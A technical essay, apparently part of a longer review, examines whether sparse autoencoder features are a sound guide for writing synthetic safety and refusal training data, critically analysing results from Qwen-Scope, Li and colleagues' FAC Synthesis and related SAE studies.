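Human readers can catch mistakes that any SAE would miss, but reading a small sample gives limited assurance. If someone reads 100 random examples and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 3%, or 120 bad examples in a set of 4,000. For an inventory of a few hundred features, reading one example per feature would be a better use of time, because it would show whether each example is about the right subject.

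The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, predicts how much a sample has missed. If someone sorts 1,000 real requests into types and 60 types appear exactly once, the chance that the next request is of a new type is about 60 in 1,000, or 6%. A developer could use this to decide whether the anchor data is large enough.

The estimate would be misleading for a synthetic set with one example per feature. It would be close to 100% because the developer planned for nearly every type to appear once. It also predicts only what the same source would produce next. Requests collected from students can't show how many kinds of customs fraud are missing.

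Held-out requests should therefore come from people who had no part in building the data, such as outside testers or users who reported a failure. *Qwen-Scope* includes a measure that a developer could use to compare them with the synthetic set. For two sets of texts $A$ and $B$, it gives the share of $A$'s features that also fire on $B$:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|F(A) \cap F(B)|}{|F(A)|}$$

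The overlap depends on which set is $A$ and which is $B$. The Qwen Team found that MATH, a set of competition problems, covers 63% of the features in GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, but GSM8K covers only 10% of the features in MATH. If $A$ is the held-out requests and $B$ is the synthetic set, a low overlap would suggest that the synthetic set misses some kinds of requests.

All of these checks could still miss a combination, such as a familiar crime in an unusual grammatical form. Kim and colleagues describe a software-testing method that addresses this. It trains a separate network to summarise each input as a few hidden variables, then measures how many combinations of their values the tests include. They report that its scores correlate strongly with finding faults. Neither of the two main studies used a similar method on safety data.

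### Using the same dictionary twice

After choosing training data with a dictionary, a developer may want to use the same features to check the trained model. For example, they could collect requests that activate the robbery feature and see how many the model refuses. This check is weaker than it looks because the same features were used to select both the training data and the test requests.

Suppose the feature fires on 70% of robbery requests. Verification has removed the other 30% from the training data, and the check also omits them. If the model refuses 98% of the requests that fire the feature and 80% of those that don't, the check gives a refusal rate of 98%, but the true rate is 92.6%. A concept that isn't in the dictionary would have no training examples or test requests. Li and colleagues' second round has the same limitation, since it used the same set of features to look for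 remaining gaps.

Fine-tuning can also change what a feature responds to. The Qwen Team trained their SAE on the base model, so its features may fit the fine-tuned model's activations less well. Choosing data by features probably causes less distortion than putting features in the training loss, as the team did to reduce language switching. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on selected examples, a loss term directly rewards the model for suppressing a feature, and the model might do that without changing the behaviour the developer cares about.

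A developer could use part of the dictionary as an independent check by setting aside some target features before writing any data. With 400 targets, they might write examples for 200 and use the other 200 only for checking. If coverage of the first group rose to 99% while coverage of the second went from 40% to 45%, the new data would have added little beyond its direct targets. Related features would have to stay in the same group, since examples about robbery would probably activate a burglary feature too. The developer would also have to leave some known gaps unfilled until after the check.

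Even then, both groups would miss whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl argue in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that measures based on a network's internals give more assurance when used with measures that don't depend on them. For safety data, this means also testing the model on requests that nobody chose or filtered with an SAE.

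## Whether higher coverage makes a model safer

A synthetic dataset can cover almost every target feature without making a model any safer. *Qwen-Scope* describes coverage as a proxy that doesn't by itself guarantee better behaviour. The case for expecting it to help depends on four premises:

1. The model already represents the harmful concept, such as forging cargo papers.
2. The seed data never connects that concept to refusal.
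3. Training on examples that fire the concept's feature creates the connection.
4. The connection holds for requests the model hasn't seen.

### What the model already represents

When Li and colleagues trained only the final layer of their toxicity classifier, adding the feature-guided examples raised its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) from 38.97 to 49.12. The underlying language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, hadn't changed, so it must already have represented much of the difference between toxic and safe queries.

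This model had already gone through safety training, though, so the result doesn't show that a base model represents the same difference. The Qwen Team's features come from a base model, but a model can have a feature for a subject without representing which requests about it are harmful.

The premises also suggest that a developer should look for gaps using the model that is going to be trained, since each model could have its own. This seems to matter less than expected. Li and colleagues wrote one synthetic set using LLaMA's features and trained classifiers on all three of their models with it:

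| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 |

For Qwen2, LLaMA's features worked better than Qwen2's own, by 1.60 to 5.13 points depending on which model wrote the examples. The researchers take this as evidence that different models share a feature space. But the features may mainly supply a good list of subjects to write about, which would be useful whether or not the model being trained had a gap in each subject.

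### Refusing without a matching example

It is much less certain that a model will fail to refuse harmful prompts when the relevant feature is missing from its training data, because refusal generalises well beyond the subjects in that data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, in which making refusals about 5% of the training data was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

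*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a similar result with very small safety sets. After training on 256 safety examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% to 6% of the harmful prompts in two test sets. A set of 256 examples is too small to cover most kinds of harm one by one, so the model must have learned something more general.

Those test sets probably contain few requests as unusual as one for forged cargo papers. A general tendency to refuse could still fail when a request is disguised, or when only a specialist would recognise the harm. A developer could check for such failures before writing any new data by fine-tuning the model on the seed data alone and testing it on a few requests for each missing feature. With 400 missing features and five requests each, this takes 2,000 responses. The developer would then need to write refusals only for the features whose requests the model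 answers. Neither of the two main studies reports this check.

### Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B

The main evidence about refusal is one experiment in *Qwen-Scope*. The paper fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 50,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, plus different sets of safety data. It chose the features from the layer-30 SAE. Every safety mixture was balanced between harmful and harmless examples. It tested each model on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's test set.

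| Safety data added | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-driven synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

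The feature-driven mixture, with 8,000 safety examples in total, came within a point of the accuracy achieved with 120,000 real examples. It also beat the mixture with untargeted synthetic examples by 5.75 points, so the gain doesn't come simply from using synthetic data.

Accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates. The model trained on the feature-driven mixture complied with 24.0% of harmful prompts (attack success) and refused 20.5% of harmless ones (over-refusal), which gives an average error of 22.25% and an accuracy of 77.75%. Compared with training on 8,000 real examples, over-refusal was 14 points lower and attack success was 2 points higher. The model did not get better at refusing harmful prompts, so the whole gain in accuracy comes from answering more harmless ones.

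That is a real improvement for users, but not the one the four premises predict. If the seed data lacked refusals for many harmful concepts, supplying them should have reduced attack success. Adding real data didn't reduce it consistently either. The rate was 22.0% with 8,000 real examples and 24.0% with 200,000, even though the larger set must cover more features. For these test prompts, missing subjects don't seem to be the main reason attacks succeed.

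### A better boundary or a lower guard

A model can refuse fewer harmless prompts just by becoming less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates that willingness from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. It measures the ability as

$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate on harmful prompts}) - z(\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that simply refuses less lowers both terms, and $d'$ stays the same.

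By this measure, the model with no safety data, the one with 8,000 real examples and the one with untargeted synthetic examples all score about 1.2. Their error rates are very different mainly because some refuse more readily than others. The feature-driven model scores 1.53 and the model with 120,000 real examples scores 1.60. This suggests that the feature-driven data improved the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, at least a little.

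How far to trust the difference depends on the number of test prompts, which the account of the experiment doesn't give. All 14 error rates in the table are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. On that assumption, the 95% margins of error are:

| Feature-driven mixture compared with | Change in attack success | Change in over-refusal | Change in accuracy |
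|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | +2.0 ± 8.2 | −14.0 ± 8.6 | +6.0 ± 6.0 |
| Mixture with untargeted synthetic examples | +4.0 ± 8.1 | −15.5 ± 8.7 | +5.75 ± 5.9 |

The fall in over-refusal is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The rises in accuracy and in $d'$ (0.36 ± 0.38 over the real examples) are at the edge of what chance could produce. Attack success could have gone up or down by several points. Every model answered the same prompts, so comparing the answers prompt by prompt would probably narrow these margins of error.

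They also leave out variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can give different models, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the LoRA weights are random. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), a study of refusal training in Arabic, calls one model's result "threshold-sensitive across seeds" (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). *Qwen-Scope* reports one set of figures per mixture, without error bars. Over-refusal on real data rose from 34.5% to 43.0% between 8,000 and 40,000 examples, then dropped to 21.5% at 120,000. Some of that movement may be due to random variation between runs.

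The experiment also used only one model and one way of fine-tuning it. In Li and colleagues' toxicity task, LoRA scored best, and training all the weights scored clearly worse, which they attribute to overfitting on about 200 toxic examples. The feature-driven advantage might therefore change if a developer trained all of Qwen3-8B's weights.

Training on the new data did little visible harm to performance on other tests. The feature-driven model scored highest of the seven models on IFEval (53.23%) and on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods (57.32%). On the maths problems in GSM8K, it scored 77.03%, compared with 79.00% for the model trained with no safety data and 82.56% for the one trained with 120,000 real examples.

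### Why over-refusal fell

If there were 200 harmless test prompts, the number refused fell from 69 to 41. The missing features can't easily account for the whole drop of 28. They were missing from a sample of WildJailbreak, so they should be uncommon in test prompts from the same source. If there were 400 missing features, each firing on 1 prompt in 10,000, together they would fire on about 8 of the 200 test prompts, and most of the improvement would be on prompts about other subjects.

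So the new examples probably taught the model something general. It may have learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests on the same sensitive subject, which would keep it from refusing a request just because it contains an alarming word.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) presents evidence that this kind of contrast works. According to the paper, models learn to treat certain expressions from harmful training prompts as reasons to refuse, such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are also ordinary terms in database programming. The researchers built 248 harmless examples around such triggers and compared them with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Training with the small matched set caused much less over-refusal than training with the Alpaca examples, which caused a lot, and still improved safety on harmful prompts. Their method of finding triggers starts from the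 harmful training data, so it doesn't depend on finding missing features.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, some training responses only stated a refusal and others only explained what was wrong with the request. The model trained on bare refusals refused 52% of one test set's harmless prompts with 256 examples and 76% with 1,024. The model trained on explanations refused 29% at both sizes. Wording alone can therefore have a larger effect than the 14-point difference in the Qwen experiment. Wording is a less likely explanation there because the team closely followed WildJailbreak's recipe for their synthetic data.

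To help separate these explanations, the developer could write 4,000 examples by the same procedure for features that the seed data already covers, with the same balance of harmful and harmless prompts. If over-refusal fell just as much, the benefit would come from how the examples were written, but if it fell less, filling gaps would account for some of the benefit. Qwen-Scope reports only overall rates, and measuring refusals separately for requests about the missing features would show whether the intended connections had formed.

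The evidence that particular features matter for refusal is better when a method uses them directly in training. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) compares refusal-related SAE features with 100 randomly chosen features per layer in the same fine-tuning procedure. When the training data contained harmful examples, Llama 3's attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, was 40.00% with the random features and 4.04% with the refusal features. Qwen's rates were 12.88% and zero. These results support the idea that SAE features can pick out something refusal depends on, but they don't show that training on text that activates a feature will connect that feature to refusal.

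### New requests

The Qwen experiment tested the models on prompts outside the training data, but those prompts come from the same dataset as the real training examples. The synthetic examples also follow that dataset's method, with GPT-4 writing the prompts. A model could do well on the test by learning GPT-4's habits, such as the way it builds a cover story, and still handle prompts written by people poorly.

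Jiang and colleagues' own model complied far more often with requests in human-written jailbreak templates than with WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. The evidence that the model had learned when to refuse would be much stronger if feature-driven data also helped on prompts from an unrelated source. The team could also have tested rare subjects specifically, using requests from people who hadn't seen the feature descriptions. An ordinary test set contains few requests about rare subjects, so a method that worked perfectly on them might barely change the overall rate.

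### Coverage and toxicity detection

Li and colleagues provide more evidence on coverage, but for recognising toxic queries rather than refusing them. They compared synthetic datasets made with different methods and found a correlation of 0.95 between a dataset's coverage and the AUPRC of the classifier trained on it. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the datasets, was 0.90. On the other tasks, the ordinary correlation ranged from 0.72 for instruction following to 0.88 for steering sycophancy.

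Standard measures of text diversity were much worse than coverage at predicting how well a toxicity classifier would perform. The share of distinct words had a correlation of −0.58 with AUPRC, so datasets with more varied vocabulary tended to produce worse classifiers. Measures of how widely the texts varied in meaning had weak and inconsistent correlations with AUPRC.

A correlation of 0.95 is uncertain when it comes from only a few datasets. The main results list eight synthetic datasets, and with eight points the 95% interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.99. The datasets also differ in more than coverage. Some methods produce general instructions, which probably contain few toxic queries of any kind. Such a dataset would have low coverage of toxicity features and give the classifier little to learn from. Being off topic would cause both problems, even if the specific features didn't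 matter.

The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem by varying coverage within their own method. They wrote examples for only some of the missing features and trained on the result. The table gives their scores, with accuracy for reward modelling and the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo for instruction following:

| Missing features used | Toxicity detection | Reward modelling | Instruction following |
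|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 10.19 |
| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 18.06 |
| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 21.26 |

Scores rose with coverage on every task. For toxicity, the standard deviations are about half a point, so the differences are probably real. The first 30% of the features produced about two thirds of the total gain over the original score of 38.97.

With one example per feature, covering more features also means training on more data. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the toxicity experiment with 200 examples at every level of coverage. Scores still rose with coverage. Adding examples without adding features helped only slightly. These results are the best evidence in either study that coverage matters separately from the amount of data.

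This result still doesn't show what kind of coverage matters. At 30% coverage, about 64 features share the 200 examples, roughly three each, and examples written from the same feature description are likely to be similar. At 100%, the same 200 examples are spread over 214 descriptions. Any list of 214 varied toxic subjects, even one written by a person, might have had the same effect.

Another comparison in the paper has the same difficulty. Examples for randomly chosen features gave a score of 50.61, and examples for missing, relevant features gave 62.60. The examples for random features therefore produced about half of the gain over 38.97. The other half could come from choosing relevant features, from choosing missing ones, or from both. Testing examples for relevant features that the seed data already covered would show how much choosing missing features adds.

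None of these scores measures refusal, although a developer could use the classifier to block harmful requests before the model answers them.

The study's closest test of refusal is the safety section of RewardBench, where the reward model's score rose from 51.89%, close to guessing, to 75.63%. This gain was a side effect, since the researchers had aimed the new data at helpfulness features. They didn't use the reward model to train a chat model.

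### The error bound

Li and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for coverage. They start with a limit on the gap between a model's average loss on its synthetic training data and its expected loss on the real task:

$$\mathrm{Err} \le 2C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}) + |R - \hat{R}|$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of real prompts and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of synthetic prompts. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If 10% of real prompts and 4% of synthetic ones are about theft, the distance is at least 0.06. The last term is the sampling error, which the entropy formula behind the strong and weak pairs is meant to limit.

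Coverage enters through the first term. It's hard to measure total variation between texts, so the researchers replace it with a limit based on features:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{gen}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \varepsilon\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of features in real and synthetic prompts, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. The divergence is a sum over features, so if any feature $i$ occurs in real prompts but never in synthetic ones, $Q(i)$ is zero and the whole divergence is infinite. Covering every missing feature makes it finite, which is the formal reason for filling gaps.

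But the divergence can be infinite even when the distributions differ very little. If a feature fires on 0.1% of real prompts and on no synthetic ones, and the distributions otherwise match as closely as possible, the total variation distance is 0.001. The missing feature then adds at most $0.002C$ to the error limit. The KL version of the limit is infinite, which is useless because no loss can exceed $C$.

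Filling gaps can even increase the distance between the safety data and real prompts. In the invented example below, rare subjects make up 2% of real prompts but half of the safety data after synthesis, which could happen if a developer mixed 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples.

| Situation | Share of real prompts | Share of training data | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
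| One rare subject missing | 0.1% | 0% | 0.001 | Infinite |
| Many rare subjects missing | 2% | 0% | 0.02 | Infinite |
| The same subjects after synthesis | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Synthesis makes the KL divergence finite but raises the total variation from 0.02 to 0.48. By the original limit, the new dataset is worse than the one with gaps. In their appendix, Li and colleagues use a simplified divergence that gives every feature equal weight, so it can't show this problem.

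The data may still be useful, because training on rare cases more often than they occur can help a model learn them, but this benefit doesn't follow from the theorem. For safety, a better reason to cover rare requests is that some failures do far more harm than others, which a limit on average loss doesn't reflect. If a type of request makes up 0.1% of traffic but a failure on it does 1,000 times as much harm, it matters about as much as all the other requests together.

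The term $\varepsilon$ accounts for differences between real and synthetic texts that activate the same features. A natural question about robbery and an awkward one that copies a trigger phrase could have the same activations, so this term can be large even when coverage is perfect. The researchers acknowledge that their objective doesn't reduce it, and suggest showing the generator real passages that activate the feature to bring its writing closer to real prompts.

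The limit on the sampling error has a separate weakness. It depends on the entropy of the whole dataset, $H(S)$, divided by the number of examples, $n$. If the examples are independent, as the theorem assumes, and each has entropy $h$, then $H(S) = nh$ and the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,nh} + \frac{c}{n}\,nh = \sqrt{2\sigma^2 h} + ch$$

The limit is the same for 200 examples as for 200,000 because the number of examples no longer appears in it. An earlier line of the proof uses the mutual information between the dataset and the trained weights, which measures how much the weights reveal about the data. This can grow more slowly than the dataset, and the limit can then shrink. Replacing the mutual information with the dataset's full entropy amounts to assuming that the model memorises all the data.

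Li and colleagues argue that requiring more features narrows what the generator can write and so lowers the entropy. But in their appendix they prove only that a lower limit on the total entropy falls, which could happen without the entropy itself changing. Their treatment of the distribution gap also requires a loss that can't exceed $C$, yet they motivate their treatment of sampling error by saying that language-model losses often have no maximum. The experiments with partial coverage are therefore better evidence that coverage helps than the error bound is.

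### Replication and related studies

No independent team appears to have repeated the Qwen Team's refusal experiment or Li and colleagues' toxicity experiments. Two later studies test a related idea, choosing existing instruction data by its SAE features.

*H-MSAE* (2026) selects 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 collection, using a measure that combines concept coverage with example quality. Models trained on the selection did better than models trained on a random 50,000 or on the full collection, at all three scales tested. The gains over competing selection methods were larger on subjective tests than on objective ones. Because the measure includes quality, the result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

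*Follow the Features* (2026) looks at how strongly and consistently features fire across a dataset, not only whether they fire. The researchers compare the data they select with random selections, two other selection methods and the full dataset. They leave open how the selected features relate to what a model learns from the data. Both studies concern general instruction following, so neither can confirm an effect on refusals.

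A team repeating the refusal experiment could start with the SAEs that the Qwen Team released, using several training runs and a larger test set. Training a new SAE could change the list of missing features, so if the replication failed, it would be hard to tell whether the original result was wrong or the new list was different. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in tests on three language models and four SAE designs, an SAE's usual quality scores were a poor guide to whether another training run would recover the same features. The features kept becoming more reproducible with more training data.

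## Whether sparse autoencoder features are a sound guide

The coverage experiments do not show whether a developer needs an SAE to decide what to write. Developers can also guide synthesis with harm categories, measures of text diversity, embeddings or training gradients. Li and colleagues compared feature-guided data with data from several rival methods, and the feature-guided data did best. However, other researchers have found serious faults in SAEs, some of which directly affect the list of missing features.

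### Rival ways to decide what to write

Each synthesis method in the main comparison produced 200 examples for the toxicity classifier. Prismatic Synthesis uses gradients, which describe how a training example would change the model's weights, to find rare kinds of example and generate more of them. SynAlign is meant to spread its examples out by maximising the distances between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The other methods mostly expand or rewrite instructions. The table gives AUPRC and its standard deviation for two ways of training the classifier.

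| Training data | Guide to synthesis | LoRA | Final layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | None | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 38.97 ± 2.74 |
| Full human-labelled dataset | None | 49.59 ± 2.29 | 44.31 ± 1.14 |
| Magpie | Open-ended prompting | 44.18 ± 4.61 | 37.97 ± 0.35 |
| Evol-Instruct | Repeated rewriting | 49.47 ± 3.35 | 45.07 ± 0.96 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | Gradients | 52.11 ± 6.36 | 45.43 ± 0.88 |
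| SynAlign | Embedding distances | 58.83 ± 3.80 | 42.68 ± 0.48 |
| FAC Synthesis | Missing features | 62.60 ± 4.41 | 49.12 ± 0.49 |

The same method has very different scores in the two columns, even though the task is the same, because LoRA also adjusts the language model's internal processing, while the right-hand column shows results from training only the classifier's final layer. According to an appendix, the toxicity comparisons train only the final layer unless the paper specifies otherwise. The experiments on temperature, partial coverage and transfer between models therefore use 49.12 as the full method's score, while the tests of annotation errors and dictionary size use 62.60.

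With LoRA, FAC Synthesis leads SynAlign by 3.77 points, less than one standard deviation of either score. If each score averages three runs, as in the steering task, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance. When only the final layer is trained, FAC Synthesis has a much clearer lead of 3.69 points over Prismatic Synthesis, with standard deviations below 1. SynAlign drops to seventh of the eight synthetic datasets in that setting. FAC Synthesis comes first in both settings, which is better evidence than either lead alone. It also led by a wide margin in instruction following, where its model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 21.26% of the time, compared with 11.06% for SynAlign.

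The gain over the starting data is harder to interpret. The starting score and its standard deviation are identical in the columns for LoRA and final-layer training, although the two methods should give different results. The researchers may have measured the score once and reported it in both columns. If they measured it with only the final layer trained, some of the 23.63-point gain under LoRA comes from LoRA itself. This wouldn't affect the comparisons between synthetic datasets.

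Beating the full human-labelled dataset is also less impressive than it sounds, because its toxicity labels depend only on which collection a query came from. Some of the attackers' queries are probably harmless but labelled toxic, and the classifier learns those errors.

None of the rival methods starts from a list of harm categories, which is the guide a safety team would most likely use. FAC Synthesis has an advantage because its judge selects features using a written list of toxic intents, while a method like Magpie isn't aimed at toxicity. A fairer test would give the generator the same list and ask for 200 varied queries. The Qwen Team's comparison with untargeted safety data is closer to that test. The untargeted data did worse than their feature-driven data, though chance could just about explain the difference.

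Text diversity looks like a poor guide to classifier performance, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues found that datasets with more varied grammar tended to produce worse classifiers, with a correlation of −0.66. Bigram entropy, which is high when a dataset uses many word pairs about equally often, correlated positively with performance, at 0.57. With eight datasets, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to pass the usual significance test. Only the correlation for feature coverage passes.

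### Coverage without an SAE

Li and colleagues also tested whether coverage would work as well without an SAE. They clustered the texts by the language model's raw activations and wrote examples for clusters with too few texts. The resulting classifier scored 45.57, lower than the 50.61 scored by a classifier trained on examples for randomly chosen SAE features.

The gap between the clusters' 45.57 and the full method's 62.60 overstates the benefit of the SAE, because a language model had picked out the relevant features for the full method and the paper mentions no similar step for the clusters. Comparing the clusters with random features is fairer and leaves a difference of about five points. The paper gives no standard deviations for this test, but those for LoRA in the main comparison range from about 2 to 6 points. A developer could also build a much stronger alternative to the SAE by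 having a language model describe the texts in each cluster and reject irrelevant clusters.

The paper adds a proof that clusters measure coverage less accurately than features. It assigns each feature $i$ to the cluster that most often contains the texts that fire it:

$$\phi(i) = \arg\max_j \Pr(\text{text is in cluster } j \mid \text{feature } i \text{ fires})$$

The cluster method treats a feature as covered if the new data includes any text from its cluster. Suppose the robbery and burglary features both belong to a cluster about property crime. If the new data includes a question about burglary, the method marks both features as covered, even if the robbery feature never fires. The proof shows that the share of such mistakes can't be negative, and that the SAE makes none.

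The SAE makes no mistakes in the proof only because the proof defines coverage by SAE features. If it defined coverage by clusters instead, the same argument would make clusters exact and features the approximation. The proof therefore can't show whether features or clusters better match the kinds of request that a safety dataset needs.

Gradients have a stronger theoretical case than clusters because they show how training on an example would change the model, while a feature shows only what the model responds to in the text. Li and colleagues object that gradients are hard to reuse because they depend on one version of a model and one training setup. Gradients also lack descriptions, so a developer can't use them to list missing subjects. Training an SAE takes a modest amount of compute up front. Li and colleagues trained theirs in about 4.4 hours on four H100 processors, and several tasks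 can share it.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on using SAE features to detect harmful intent in prompts. They compared SAE features with linear probes on the chat model Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with a small number of feature activations.

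The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added, and some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request inside an innocent instruction, such as one to count the words in it. Another 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

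The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, and they worked on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had lost some information about harmful intent.

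That last result matters most for finding gaps. A developer doesn't need a single feature for harm in general, because the target inventory contains hundreds of narrower features. But information that the SAE discards can't activate any feature, so it can't show up in the inventory or the list of missing features.

Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a broader study of probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested conditions in which SAEs seemed likely to help, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but according to the abstract, combining them with ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement over combining ordinary methods alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers were misled several times by promising SAE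 results that disappeared once they found a strong alternative. The cluster comparison in FAC Synthesis also needs to be tested against strong alternatives.

Unlike the negative classification studies, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features beat both the model's hidden states and simple word counts at safety-related classification. The features reached a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, above 0.8. Recording only whether a feature fires, and not how strongly, maintained or improved performance. Coverage also ignores firing strength. How a study combines activations across tokens greatly affects its results, which may be one reason the studies disagree.

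Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, questioned whether the DeepMind experiment tested the quality of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. He thinks a fairer test would be to have people read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use. That process is closer to how a developer builds a target inventory.

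Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He thought SAEs had so far been most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses. Peng and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that features are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones.

The data-writing method first uses an SAE to discover subjects that a dataset might lack, and a few bad features on that list do little harm. It then uses the SAE to check whether each new prompt activates its target feature. This second step is detection of a known concept, which SAEs have done poorly. A developer could use the SAE to make the list and then have a language model check each prompt against the feature's description. That would also keep good examples that don't activate the feature.

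### Concepts that never get a feature

If an SAE has no feature for a concept, its features can't show that a dataset lacks examples of that concept. Researchers can't count such concepts in a real language model because nobody has a complete list of what the model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features. Each vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 features on average. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, and checked how many of the original features each SAE had learned.

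When all the features were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. The researchers then made the frequencies uneven, as they are in real text, with some features active in about 1 vector in 16 and others in fewer than 1 in 300,000. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of these features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Each of the four accounted for about 71% of the variance in the vectors, so the difference didn't show up in the usual measure of reconstruction.

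Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. If the top-k SAE had learned exactly the most common 43%, the rarest feature it learned would have been active in about 1 vector in 1,100. The threshold would be different in a real model, because real activation vectors are much larger and real features tend to occur together. But training rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever occurs most often, so any SAE is less likely to learn rare concepts. A model could represent requests for forged cargo papers well even if its SAE had no feature for them.

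Both data-writing studies use top-k SAEs, which performed best in this test. But the method is meant to find rare requests, for which the SAE's dictionary is least reliable. Lowering the firing threshold or asking the judge to accept more features can't correct this, because both steps apply only to features already in the dictionary.

The outcome also depends partly on chance, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Li and colleagues repeated their instruction-following training with three random seeds and got similar scores, but they do not report retraining the dictionary with a different seed.

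A developer could train several dictionaries and combine their lists of features. If each dictionary had a 60% chance of learning a particular rare concept, the chance that at least one learned it would be 84% with two dictionaries and 94% with three. These figures assume the dictionaries miss concepts independently. If they all miss the concept because it's rare, training more dictionaries on the same text won't help much.

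Feature absorption can make the list wrong even when the dictionary has learned the concept. If the only cheating questions in the seed data are about hiding a phone in an exam, a narrower feature for hidden phones may stop the cheating feature from activating, and the list then shows a gap that doesn't exist. The more dangerous mistake is to miss a real gap, which might happen if a judge sees only phones in the narrower feature's description and rejects it as irrelevant. The dataset could then cover the broad cheating feature but have no questions about phones in exams, and the list wouldn't show the gap.

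### Readable features from random directions

A feature with a clear description can look like a real unit of the model's processing. To test whether it is one, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. In one version, the feature directions were random and never changed. In another, the encoder weights were fixed, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

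The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the normal ones. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on a test of how well descriptions of features predict their activation. They classified texts by a single feature with 69% accuracy, compared with 72%, and scored 0.73, compared with 0.72, on a test of editing facts in the model. Their features also had sensible descriptions, such as words for measurements or quantities.

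The word "random" is a little misleading, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen features had a lot of room to learn. When the directions couldn't move at all, the SAE accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal one, and did worse at editing facts. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of the features had description scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

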